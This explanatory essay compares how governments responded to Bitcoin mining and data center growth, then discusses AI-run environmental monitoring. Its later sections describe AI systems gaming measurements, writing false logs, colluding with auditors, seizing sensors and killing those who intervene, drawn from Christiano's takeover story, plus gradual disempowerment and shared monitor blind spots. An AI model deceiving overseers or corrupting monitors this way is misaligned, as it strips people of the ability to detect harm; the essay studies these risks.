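Bitcoin mining and AI data centers are the closest existing examples of industries made up almost entirely of machines. Both fill large buildings with computers that run day and night with few staff, and both have at times grown much faster than the rest of the economy. Governments have had several years to react to them, so the speed of those reactions can be compared with the two-year and eleven-year responses assumed for waste heat.

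### Why mining uses power

Bitcoin records transactions in a shared ledger instead of relying on a bank. Miners around the world run computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to the ledger. To win, a computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of calculation (Neumueller, 2023, *Bitcoin electricity consumption*). The winning miner receives newly created bitcoins and transaction fees. Computers can solve the puzzle only by repeated guessing, so a miner with twice as many machines wins about twice as often.

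When more machines join, the software makes the puzzle harder, so a new block still appears about every ten minutes. The extra machines use more electricity without producing more bitcoins. More efficient chips don't necessarily save electricity either, because miners tend to add machines as long as it's profitable.

The value of the reward limits how much electricity miners can afford. In December 2025 they earned 450 new bitcoins a day, worth about $40 million at roughly $90,000 each. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 300 billion kilowatt-hours, or 300 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. Actual use was about 190 TWh, since miners also pay for machines and buildings. The number of new bitcoins halves roughly every four years, so the limit halves too unless the price doubles.

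### Bitcoin's electricity use since 2017

Nobody meters the whole network. The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in 2019, starts from the network's total computing power and assumes that miners switch off any machine that loses money. Its first version also assumed that every profitable model less than five years old did an equal share of the work. This counted too many old, inefficient machines when prices were high. In 2023 the researchers corrected the method and lowered their estimate for 2021 from 104 TWh to 89, according to Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?*

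| Period | Electricity use per year at the start | At the end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to October 2020 (older method) | about 7 TWh | about 67 TWh | just over 1 year |
| 2021 to 2023 (revised method) | 89 TWh | about 120 TWh | 4.6 years |
| June 2024 to December 2025 (surveys of miners) | 138 TWh | about 190 TWh | 3.3 years |

The 138 TWh in the last row was about 0.5% of the world's electricity use, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025). The 190 TWh figure is preliminary and comes from a survey of companies with slightly more than half of the world's mining capacity, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. Emissions rose less than electricity use, from about 40 to 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, because the companies reported using more hydropower and other low-carbon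 sources.

For almost four years, then, Bitcoin's electricity use grew about as fast as Binder expects an automated economy to grow. Even experts could only guess how much electricity Bitcoin used, and the index's lowest and highest possible values for 2023 were 67 and 240 TWh, nearly two doublings apart. With that much uncertainty about an industry that doubles every year, experts couldn't tell whether it would reach a dangerous level in, say, two years or four.

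### China's ban

The first warning came in January 2009, a few weeks after Bitcoin's launch, when the programmer Hal Finney wrote that he was thinking about how to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions if many people came to use it. In 2014 Karl O'Dwyer and David Malone, two researchers in Ireland, published an estimate of Bitcoin's power use and compared it with Ireland's.

By then China was becoming the centre of the industry because it had cheap coal power in the north and hydropower in the south-west. Its government hesitated for years. In January 2018 officials told local governments to guide miners towards an orderly exit. In April 2019 the state planning agency proposed adding mining to a list of industries to eliminate, but it dropped the proposal in November. At the time China had about three-quarters of the world's computing power used for mining.

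China's share of Bitcoin's computing power had fallen to 46% by April 2021. On 21 May a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, mainly because of the financial risks. During June one province after another ordered miners to shut down, and by early July the global network's computing power had fallen by about half. According to Cambridge's map of the industry, China's share in July and August was zero.

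Many of the machines went abroad. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) lists North America, Latin America, Central Asia and Africa as destinations. The American share of world mining rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. There were too few buildings with enough power to take all the machines, and Neumueller cites evidence that even the newest models sat in warehouses. Still, the network regained its old computing power by the end of the year, and it used more electricity in 2022 than in 2021.

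The move also made mining dirtier for a time. Alex de Vries, a Dutch researcher who studies the energy use of computing, estimated with colleagues that the renewable share of mining's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021, because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower.

Some miners had never left China. Cambridge's map uses login locations reported by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. In September 2021, the month China declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal, the map showed China's share of world mining jumping from zero to 22%. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners had rebuilt so much capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining secretly, disguising their location by connecting through foreign servers, and had then become less careful. In October 2025,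 Hashrate Index, an industry data service, put China's share at about 14%.

A powerful government can therefore shut down a large part of a machine industry within weeks, once it has decided to. But the decision came over three years after the first instructions to local officials, and one country's ban stopped the industry's growth for at most about six months. Evasion was unusually easy because a Bitcoin mine needs only a shed, an internet connection and a power supply. A steelworks would be hard to hide and even harder to move abroad.

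### A survey that miners stopped

Many of the displaced machines ended up in the United States, where the government knew little about them. In September 2022 the White House science office recommended that agencies collect data on mining's energy use. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) eventually estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity.

In January 2024 the EIA decided to survey bitcoin miners directly. A new survey normally requires a period of public comment, so the agency asked the White House budget office for emergency approval. It argued that the price of bitcoin had risen by about half in three months, which would encourage more mining, and that a cold spell had just strained the grid. The budget office approved the request on 26 January. The survey required 82 companies to report their electricity use every month until July.

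On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued to stop the survey, arguing that there was no emergency and that the questions would expose confidential business information. A federal judge in Texas suspended the survey the next day. About a week later the EIA settled the case by agreeing to end the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with the normal comment procedure.

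The miners had a reasonable legal argument, since a rise in the price of bitcoin is weak grounds for declaring an emergency. But the case exposes a problem for any plan to count factories instead of waiting to measure their damage. Counting works only if companies have to answer, and they can go to court to avoid answering, as the miners did when the government had only sent them a questionnaire.

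Texas did better by first passing a law, in 2023, that required the largest mining sites on the state's main grid to register. The state utility commission set a deadline of 1 February 2025. Worldwide figures still rely on miners who volunteer data, which distorts the results. In the first edition of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, American sites made up 75.4% of reported activity, which probably overstates the country's true share because American companies were more willing to respond.

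### How fast data centers are growing

Data centers, which run websites, company software and, increasingly, AI, are a larger industry than Bitcoin mining and have more customers. Their electricity use grew by 12% a year for five years, to about 415 TWh in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that use grew by 17% that year, and faster in data centers that specialise in AI. The agency expects total use to double by 2030 and use by AI-focused data centers to triple.

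The standard reference for data center electricity use in the United States is a study that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in December 2024. It estimated that data centers used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, in 2023. Its forecast runs only to 2028.

| What is growing | Period | Change in electricity use | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers worldwide | five years to 2024 | 12% a year | 6.1 years |
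| Data centers worldwide | 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Data centers worldwide, forecast | 2025–2030 | twofold | 5 years |
| AI-focused data centers worldwide, forecast | 2025–2030 | threefold | 3.2 years |
| American data centers | 2018–2023 | 76 to 176 TWh | 4.1 years |
| American data centers, forecast | 2023–2028 | 176 to 325–580 TWh | 2.9–5.7 years |

The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the electricity industry, expects data centers to use between 9% and 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% now, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects data centers to account for about half of the growth in American electricity demand through 2030.

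Even in the fastest of these forecasts, data centers double about a third as often as an automated economy might. Physical shortages, rather than a lack of money, are holding them back. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory chips and the equipment for packaging advanced chips. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026.

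### Dublin, Texas and Brussels

Ireland was among the first countries to limit data centers. Data centers' share of the country's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021, with much of the growth around Dublin. In June 2021 the energy regulator warned that without action consumers might face rolling blackouts. That November it told the grid operators to favor projects in less crowded parts of the grid and projects that could generate their own power. In practice, EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, stopped offering new connections around Dublin and indicated the pause would last until about 2028.

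Five months from a formal warning to a binding rule is quick, but data centers' share of Irish electricity kept rising and reached 22% in 2024, because companies with existing connection agreements continued to build and fill their sites. Other developers applied to connect to the gas network so they could run their own generators. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the pause with conditions. A new data center must have generators or batteries that can match its demand, and after a transition period it must cover 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power from Ireland.

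Texas, which has been much keener to attract data centers, passed a law on large power users in June 2025. It covers sites that need 75 megawatts or more, roughly the average demand of 60,000 American homes. New sites must let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency, pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. The law protects other customers from blackouts and from paying for power lines that go unused, but it doesn't limit how many data centers companies can build.

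Federal policy has mostly aimed to connect data centers faster. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. That December, the commission ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, to write clear rules for data centers that connect directly to a power station.

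The European Union began with measurement, and since 2024 it has required operators of all but the smallest data centers to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. Many missed the first deadline, in September 2024, but they are legally required to report, a requirement the EIA was unable to secure for American miners.

### Moratoria in the United States

American opinion turned against data centers quickly. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that state and federal legislators introduced almost 400 bills about them in the year to August 2026. In the previous few years, about 32% of such bills offered new or larger incentives to build data centers. In the 2026 sessions only 11% did, and some of those incentives were for reducing the harm, for example by using nuclear power.

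Local governments acted first. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had tried to pause construction. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

New York restricted Bitcoin mining with temporary freezes before turning to data centers. In March 2018 the small city of Plattsburgh stopped accepting new mines for 18 months because existing ones had used so much of its cheap hydropower that residents' winter electricity bills jumped. In November 2022 the state put a two-year freeze on new permits for fossil-fuel plants that supply miners. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the state legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits in early June 2026.

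On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order pausing new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). At the time, projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections were waiting in the state, though not all of them were data centers. Some legislators want the state to go further, and in early December a bill with stringent rules was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

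In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue that governments should hold data center companies accountable, which a pause doesn't do by itself. They are right that a moratorium is not a permanent solution. It slows growth while officials write better rules, but it may only move construction to another state.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

The clearest example of diversion is xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. In June 2024 it announced plans to build what it called the world's largest supercomputer, Colossus, in an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

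Most of the timeline comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The centre represents groups that oppose the turbines, so it is a party to the dispute, but press reports and court documents support its main dates.

| | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines start to arrive | June 2024 | August 2025 |
| Outsiders notice them | by August 2024 | November 2025 |
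| Company applies for a permit | January 2025 | January 2026 |
| Regulator grants it | 2 July 2025, for 15 turbines | 10 March 2026, for 41 turbines |
| Largest published count | 35, in April 2025 | 69, in July 2026 |

Neighbours noticed the Memphis turbines within two months. On 1 August 2024 the law centre asked the county health department for the permits and learned there were none. On 10 August the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported the same. Counting the turbines took until April 2025, when photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 of them, more than twice the number the company had disclosed. The mayor said that only 15 were running, but a second flight with a thermal camera found more than 30 of them hot, a sign that they were running.

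The turbines' effect on the air took longest to detect. In August 2025, a year after residents learned of the turbines, TIME magazine reported on a study of NASA data. The study found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that helps form smog, had risen by 3% after xAI arrived.

Regulators spent that year arguing over whether the law applied. County officials relied on an exemption that they said let the turbines run for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the opponents replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had already passed, according to Fortune (2025). The county's lawyer later said that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the health department that temporary turbines needed no permit, as the Tri-State Defender reported. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* says that longstanding EPA policy does require permits for them. In January 2026 the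 agency stated in a revised rule that even portable turbines need permits.

The pressure in Memphis partly worked. In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it would sue, and xAI then removed all its unpermitted turbines. The county approved 15 permanent turbines in July, and in December the local air pollution board dismissed an appeal by six votes to one, partly because the temporary turbines were gone.

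An xAI affiliate had meanwhile bought an old power station site in Southaven, just over the Mississippi border, two weeks after the county granted the Memphis permit. Mississippi's regulator told the company that turbines on trailers would count as mobile and temporary, so they would need no permit for up to a year. Residents first learned about the turbines from their noise in November 2025. The company admitted to 27 turbines in January 2026. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that emails between the company's consultants and regulators later put the number without permits at 59. By July the regulator had counted 69 turbines, and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the largest power stations in the state.

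The NAACP sued in April 2026. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The judge refused on 19 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October she also rejected the company's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The case can now proceed, more than a year after the first turbines reached Southaven.

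Fines may not deter a company in this position. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as one violation. The data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10–12 million in revenue a year for each megawatt, so the 495 megawatts those turbines supply could bring in about $14–16 million a day. The court might count violations differently, and profit would be lower than revenue, but waiting for a grid connection could easily cost the company more than the fines.

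### Doubts about the forecasts

Many critics think forecasts of data centers' electricity demand are inflated, and similar claims have been inflated before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that computers and the internet might use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was several times too high. In December 2017 *Newsweek* reported that Bitcoin was on track to consume all the world's energy by 2020. That projection extended a few weeks of rapid growth and did not account for how the value of the mining reward limits electricity use.

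Efficiency gains have also made forecasts inaccurate. The engineer Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the amount of computing in the world's data centers grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while the centers' electricity use rose by only about 6%. The IEA finds that the electricity needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, though people are using AI more and for more demanding work.

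The weakest forecasts add up applications for grid connections. Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, so Texas now makes them disclose duplicate applications. By the end of 2025, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers would need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Regulated utilities have a reason to believe such numbers because they usually earn a return on what they build.

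The IEA's forecast does not depend on these lists, and it has been fairly accurate so far. Its 2025 forecast implied growth of about 15% a year up to 2030, and actual growth in 2025 was 17%. The agency has hardly changed its forecast since. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that supply bottlenecks have made the highest near-term scenarios less likely, but demand after 2030 could be higher than the agency expected if investment removes those bottlenecks. The critics are therefore right about the connection queues, but probably wrong if they expect rapid data center growth to end this decade.

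If a forecast for data centers is double the true figure, legislators have about four or five more years than they thought. The greater harm may be to credibility, because people who remember predictions that Bitcoin would consume all the world's energy may take the next forecast of exponential growth less seriously.

### Comparing the response times

| Case | Growth | First warning | First binding rule | Effect |
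|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | Doubled in just over a year, 2017–2020 | January 2009; first published estimate in 2014 | Plattsburgh, March 2018; China, June 2021 | Computing power halved, then recovered within about six months |
| Federal survey of miners | American share of world mining doubled in four months of 2021 | September 2022 | January 2024 | Court suspended it after four weeks; EIA destroyed the data |
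| Data centers around Dublin | Share of Irish electricity doubled about every four years | By June 2021 | November 2021 | Few new connections, but share rose from 14% to 22% by 2024 |
| AI data centers in the United States | All data centers doubled in about four years | October 2023 | Texas, June 2025; New York, July 2026 | Conditions in Texas and a pause in New York; national use still growing |
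| xAI's turbines | From none to 35 in ten months, then to 69 at a second site | August 2024 | Memphis permit, July 2025 | Unpermitted turbines left Memphis; a larger fleet followed in Mississippi |

Which warning about AI data centers counts as the first is a matter of judgement. The table uses October 2023, when de Vries published a widely reported estimate that AI servers could use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027. New York's order came 33 months later. In that time, American data centers would have increased their electricity use by about 60% at their recent growth rate, while an industry that doubled every year would have grown almost sevenfold.

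A response within two years looks realistic for a single state or country, since Ireland, Texas and Memphis all had some form of binding decision within that time. None of these decisions stopped the industry's overall growth. Bitcoin's growth has not stopped either, so its response delay has already lasted about twelve years since the first published estimate. Assuming eleven years for a worldwide response is therefore not obviously pessimistic.

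However, governments were not really trying to stop either industry worldwide. Most of them wanted data centers, and few thought Bitcoin warranted a treaty. The harm was higher electricity bills, noise, smog and a small increase in carbon emissions. Governments would presumably act with more urgency if the Earth's habitability were threatened, so these delays are weak evidence of how fast they could move in that case.

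### Small industries on human-run grids

Data centers and Bitcoin mining together used about 675 TWh in 2025, an average of 77 gigawatts, or 0.4% of the world's energy supply. Even if all their power came from plants that waste two-thirds of their fuel's energy, their heat would have to double about 15 times to reach 15 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. At the 2025 growth rate of data centers, that would take more than 60 years.

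They also depend on grids that people own and run. A utility can refuse to connect a data center, and under the Texas law it can cut one off. Transformers and power lines take years to arrive because people have to make and install them. An automated economy that built its own power stations would escape most of these limits. xAI took a small step in that direction by bringing in its own turbines, though it still needed manufacturers to supply them and a pipeline to fuel them.

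Finally, both industries have identifiable owners whom a court can fine or order to stop. This might still be true of an automated economy, at least at first. But owners can also sue, and they have sometimes got results faster than their opponents. Riot Platforms and its allies stopped the federal survey one day after they sued, while the NAACP needed six and a half months just to get past the motions to dismiss its case.

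## Handing monitoring and enforcement to AI systems

Human inspectors would fall behind an automated economy even if courts always ruled in their favor. Suppose an environmental agency has enough staff to visit each factory once a year. If the number of factories doubles annually and the staff does not grow, after five years each factory will get a visit once every 32 years. The agency could not train 32 times as many inspectors in that time, but it could copy inspection software at least as fast as companies could build factories.

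AI could also decide faster. If the economy doubled every year, AI would have to cut only a little over three years from an eleven-year response to make it fast enough. If the economy doubled every month, even a two-year response would be too slow, but an automated regulator with the power to disconnect factories could act within minutes. Stock exchanges already restrain machines in this way. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges introduced automatic halts that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly.

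### Leaks, fishing boats and felled trees

AI already does much of the searching in environmental monitoring. The older way to find methane in satellite images marks every spot where the signal exceeds a fixed threshold, including many rocks and roads. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* compares this method with five AI models working together, using images from the German EnMAP and Italian PRISMA satellites.

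| Satellite | Method | Known plumes found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnMAP | Fixed threshold | 116 | 21 | 20,264 |
| EnMAP | Five AI models | 102 | 35 | 1,302 |
| PRISMA | Fixed threshold | 123 | 20 | 57,270 |
| PRISMA | Five AI models | 113 | 30 | 2,881 |

The AI models raised about 95% fewer false alarms but missed 24 more plumes. This is a good trade for UNEP's alert system, which uses the models, because its small team could never check tens of thousands of false alarms. But the models are far from ready to order shutdowns by themselves, since they would have acted on 13 to 25 false alarms for every real plume. Two analysts check each detection, and a third must agree before UNEP notifies anyone.

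Methane-detecting satellites are now quite reliable. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released methane 481 times in the Arizona desert as 11 satellites passed overhead. Fifteen teams independently analysed the images. In good conditions, the instruments reliably detected leaks of about 50–200 kilograms an hour.

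Some of these detections lead to quick repairs. In Oman, operators fixed a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of a UNEP notification. One alert in Algeria ended a leak that had lasted for decades, according to Global Issues. By the governor's count, California's satellite programme had helped stop 50 large leaks by October 2026, up from 10 in its first six months (Newsroom America, *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite*, 2026).

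Satellites can also check what governments and companies report. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) says that satellite data suggest some countries miscount their methane emissions. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026) reports a UN estimate that companies do not properly measure methane from more than half of the world's oil and gas production.

Many ships broadcast their positions by radio, but a captain who is fishing illegally can switch the transmitter off. Radar satellites still detect the ship, even at night and through cloud, and AI can find it in the images and compare its position with the broadcasts. In 2024 researchers at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit group, reported that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data.

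Two studies in *Science* in 2025 applied the method to protected areas. Raphael Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal reserves they examined, and about two-thirds of those vessels were missing from public tracking. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues looked only at reserves that ban industrial fishing and found very little of it there. The bans therefore seem to work, and governments can now check compliance without sending a patrol boat.

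The best evidence that forest alerts change behaviour comes from an experiment in the Peruvian Amazon. Tara Slough, Jacob Kopas and Johannes Urpelainen chose 39 of 76 indigenous communities at random and gave them satellite alerts, along with training and pay for local people to patrol. These communities lost 52% less forest than the others in the first year, and 21% less in the second. Villagers still had to walk to the clearings the satellites found. By contrast, Brazil's environmental agency sometimes uses satellite images to ban farming on illegally cleared land without sending an inspector.

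### Honest readings and faster rules

Automated monitoring can make pollution data more accurate by removing people who have a reason to falsify it. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35% when China connected its city air monitors directly to the national government, which stopped local officials from adjusting the figures first. Some officials then tampered with the air samples instead. In 2016, staff in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the inlets of monitoring stations to filter out the dust. Software can catch crude tampering like this by comparing each station's readings with those of its neighbours, but not if every station in the region has the same fault.

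AI also speeds up the paperwork of regulation. In 2025 a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's chief lawyer said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days.

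These are large savings, but drafting causes only a small part of the delay. A legislature could let AI systems write and enforce rules without the usual procedures and court reviews, but those procedures and reviews exist partly to catch mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from welfare recipients. The scheme estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, which was unlawful, and wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The government took four years to stop it, even though the calculations were easy to check.

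### How people could lose independent detection

Independent detection means people can discover a harm without relying on the systems that may cause or hide it. People can still do this today. UNEP's analysts can look at the original image and overrule the software, and scientists can fill a flask with air and take it to a laboratory.

Routine measurements by people would probably be cut first. If an AI-run network covers more ground at a tenth of the price, a finance ministry will question why it also pays people to collect air samples in flasks. Budget cuts like those the US government has proposed for its climate laboratories would speed this up.

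Skills would fade next, because someone who checks a machine's readings once a year knows less about what can go wrong than someone who takes readings every day. After the experienced technicians retire, their successors may be able to operate the instruments but not to tell when one is giving a wrong reading.

Automated factories would also build the sensors, and AI would write the software that converts their raw signals into pollution readings. A low reading could then mean clean air, a fault, or an error deliberately introduced somewhere in a supply chain that no human tracks.

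Finally, other AI systems would judge the reports, because people could not read them all. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world where AI systems detect and correct most of the bad behaviour of other AI systems. He expects this even in his optimistic futures, where good AI keeps bad AI in check, and does not think it is necessarily bad. But it means everyone has to trust the AI systems as a group.

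Each of these changes would probably make monitoring cheaper and more accurate at first, so an agency would have no obvious point at which to stop. The losses would appear only when the machines were wrong. If the amount of a pollutant doubles every year, a monitoring network that shows half the true amount delays detection by a year, and one that always shows normal values gives no warning.

Christiano explains how training could produce such a network. Developers often train an AI by trying out what it proposes, measuring the result and rewarding good measurements. The system can also earn the reward by corrupting the measurement, for example by writing false logs or replacing the software that people would use to investigate. If people catch and penalise this, the system may learn to behave well, or to misbehave only where nobody will find out. Christiano says it is unclear which it would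 learn.

### Christiano's story

Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, had already described this worry at greater length in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer alignment" is the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people really want.

In the story, AI runs factories, construction, investment and weapons design, and most new factories make parts for other factories. People can no longer follow the designs, so they judge by results. Customers like the products, shareholders get paid and cities survive in war games.

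Some early failures are embarrassing. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In one war game, drones corrupt a city's communications so that everything there looks fine, then let the enemy take the city.

People fix all of these problems. They penalise advisers for frauds discovered later, audit the auditors, and add satellites and cameras so that a single false report can't fool them. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that anyone might later flag as a problem. As long as people understand the sensors, the easiest way for the systems to do this is to avoid real problems.

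But the economy keeps changing, and machines also start building the sensors and communication lines. Watchdog systems still issue warnings, but a system trained to find frightening stories always finds some, and people stop listening. When people do investigate, some AI auditors report that nothing is wrong, while more sceptical ones always report a problem but cannot explain it in terms humans understand. When people take a factory apart, they cannot tell what its machines are for.

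For a while, countries could still shut everything down, but none will do so alone, because its AI systems can forecast what its rivals would do to it. Eventually machines seize the sensors and data centers and permanently fill the records with good news, so the measures that people trained them to improve show perfect results. The machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano did not think this was the likeliest future. He wrote that the story makes alignment harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse, with each perhaps at the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. He also assumed that:

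- the AI systems reliably pursue the goal they were trained for, which is to look good to well-informed human judges, and have no secret goals of their own;
- AI is good enough at long-term planning that companies and armies have to use it to compete;
- only about three years pass between a "kind of weird" world and the end. His own guess was between three and 30, and he thought a slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problem.

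A reader asked why some inspector AI would not expose the plot to earn a large reward. Christiano answered that one would, if it could explain the danger in a way people understood. The story therefore depends on a plan that still looks harmless to people after someone has pointed out every catch. He said this assumption was more pessimistic than his usual view.

This story is also hard to believe for most of the harms that would make the Earth uninhabitable, because people would notice them even if the reports were false. They could see from an aeroplane that solar panels had covered a continent, and they would feel a lethal heatwave. The story is more convincing for an unfamiliar pollutant that people can't see or smell, as CFCs were.

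### Institutions that no longer need people

Christiano's story ends with machines attacking the sensors, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any attack. According to the paper, governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed human workers.

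A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. If it harms them too much, they can refuse, and even a dictator has to keep the soldiers loyal. A state that got its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil and depend less on taxpayers.

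A ministry funded by taxes on automated factories would lose revenue each time it closed one. Human inspectors breathe the air they measure, and they can resign or go to the newspapers if their superiors ignore them. An AI inspector would protest in these ways only if somebody had designed it to.

Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area would cause losses in others. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would make them richer. Making each AI system obey its owner would therefore not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Critch's version of the production web with automated banks ends badly for similar reasons.

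*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on an analogy with oil states that is weaker than it looks. Norway is rich in oil and very democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before it found oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian, though other researchers disagree. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. But most voters also have a selfish reason to be generous to pensioners, because they expect to become pensioners themselves, and a machine has no such reason.

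*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. If shortages or regulation interrupted it, people would have more time to notice that institutions were becoming less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible pressure on regulators, but nobody has yet observed a state that could do without its people.

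### Overtrust and lost skill

There is better evidence that people stop checking machines that are usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was nearly always correct. When the aid did not report an event that the gauges plainly showed, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, most students followed the advice anyway.

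Experts are better than novices at catching an AI's errors, but they still miss many. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A regulator that has a person approve an AI's readings may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

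Skills can also fade within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors' patients or workloads might also have changed, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

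The evidence from pilots is more mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well after years of using autopilot. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. These skills are closer to what environmental monitoring needs, because the hard part of monitoring is noticing that a normal-looking number is wrong.

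### Errors that AI models share

Using several AI systems to check one another helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five monitors each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are unrelated, all five miss only one problem in 100,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, all five miss at least 5% of problems, about 5,000 times as many. Adding a sixth monitor with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

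Real models share many mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled themselves.

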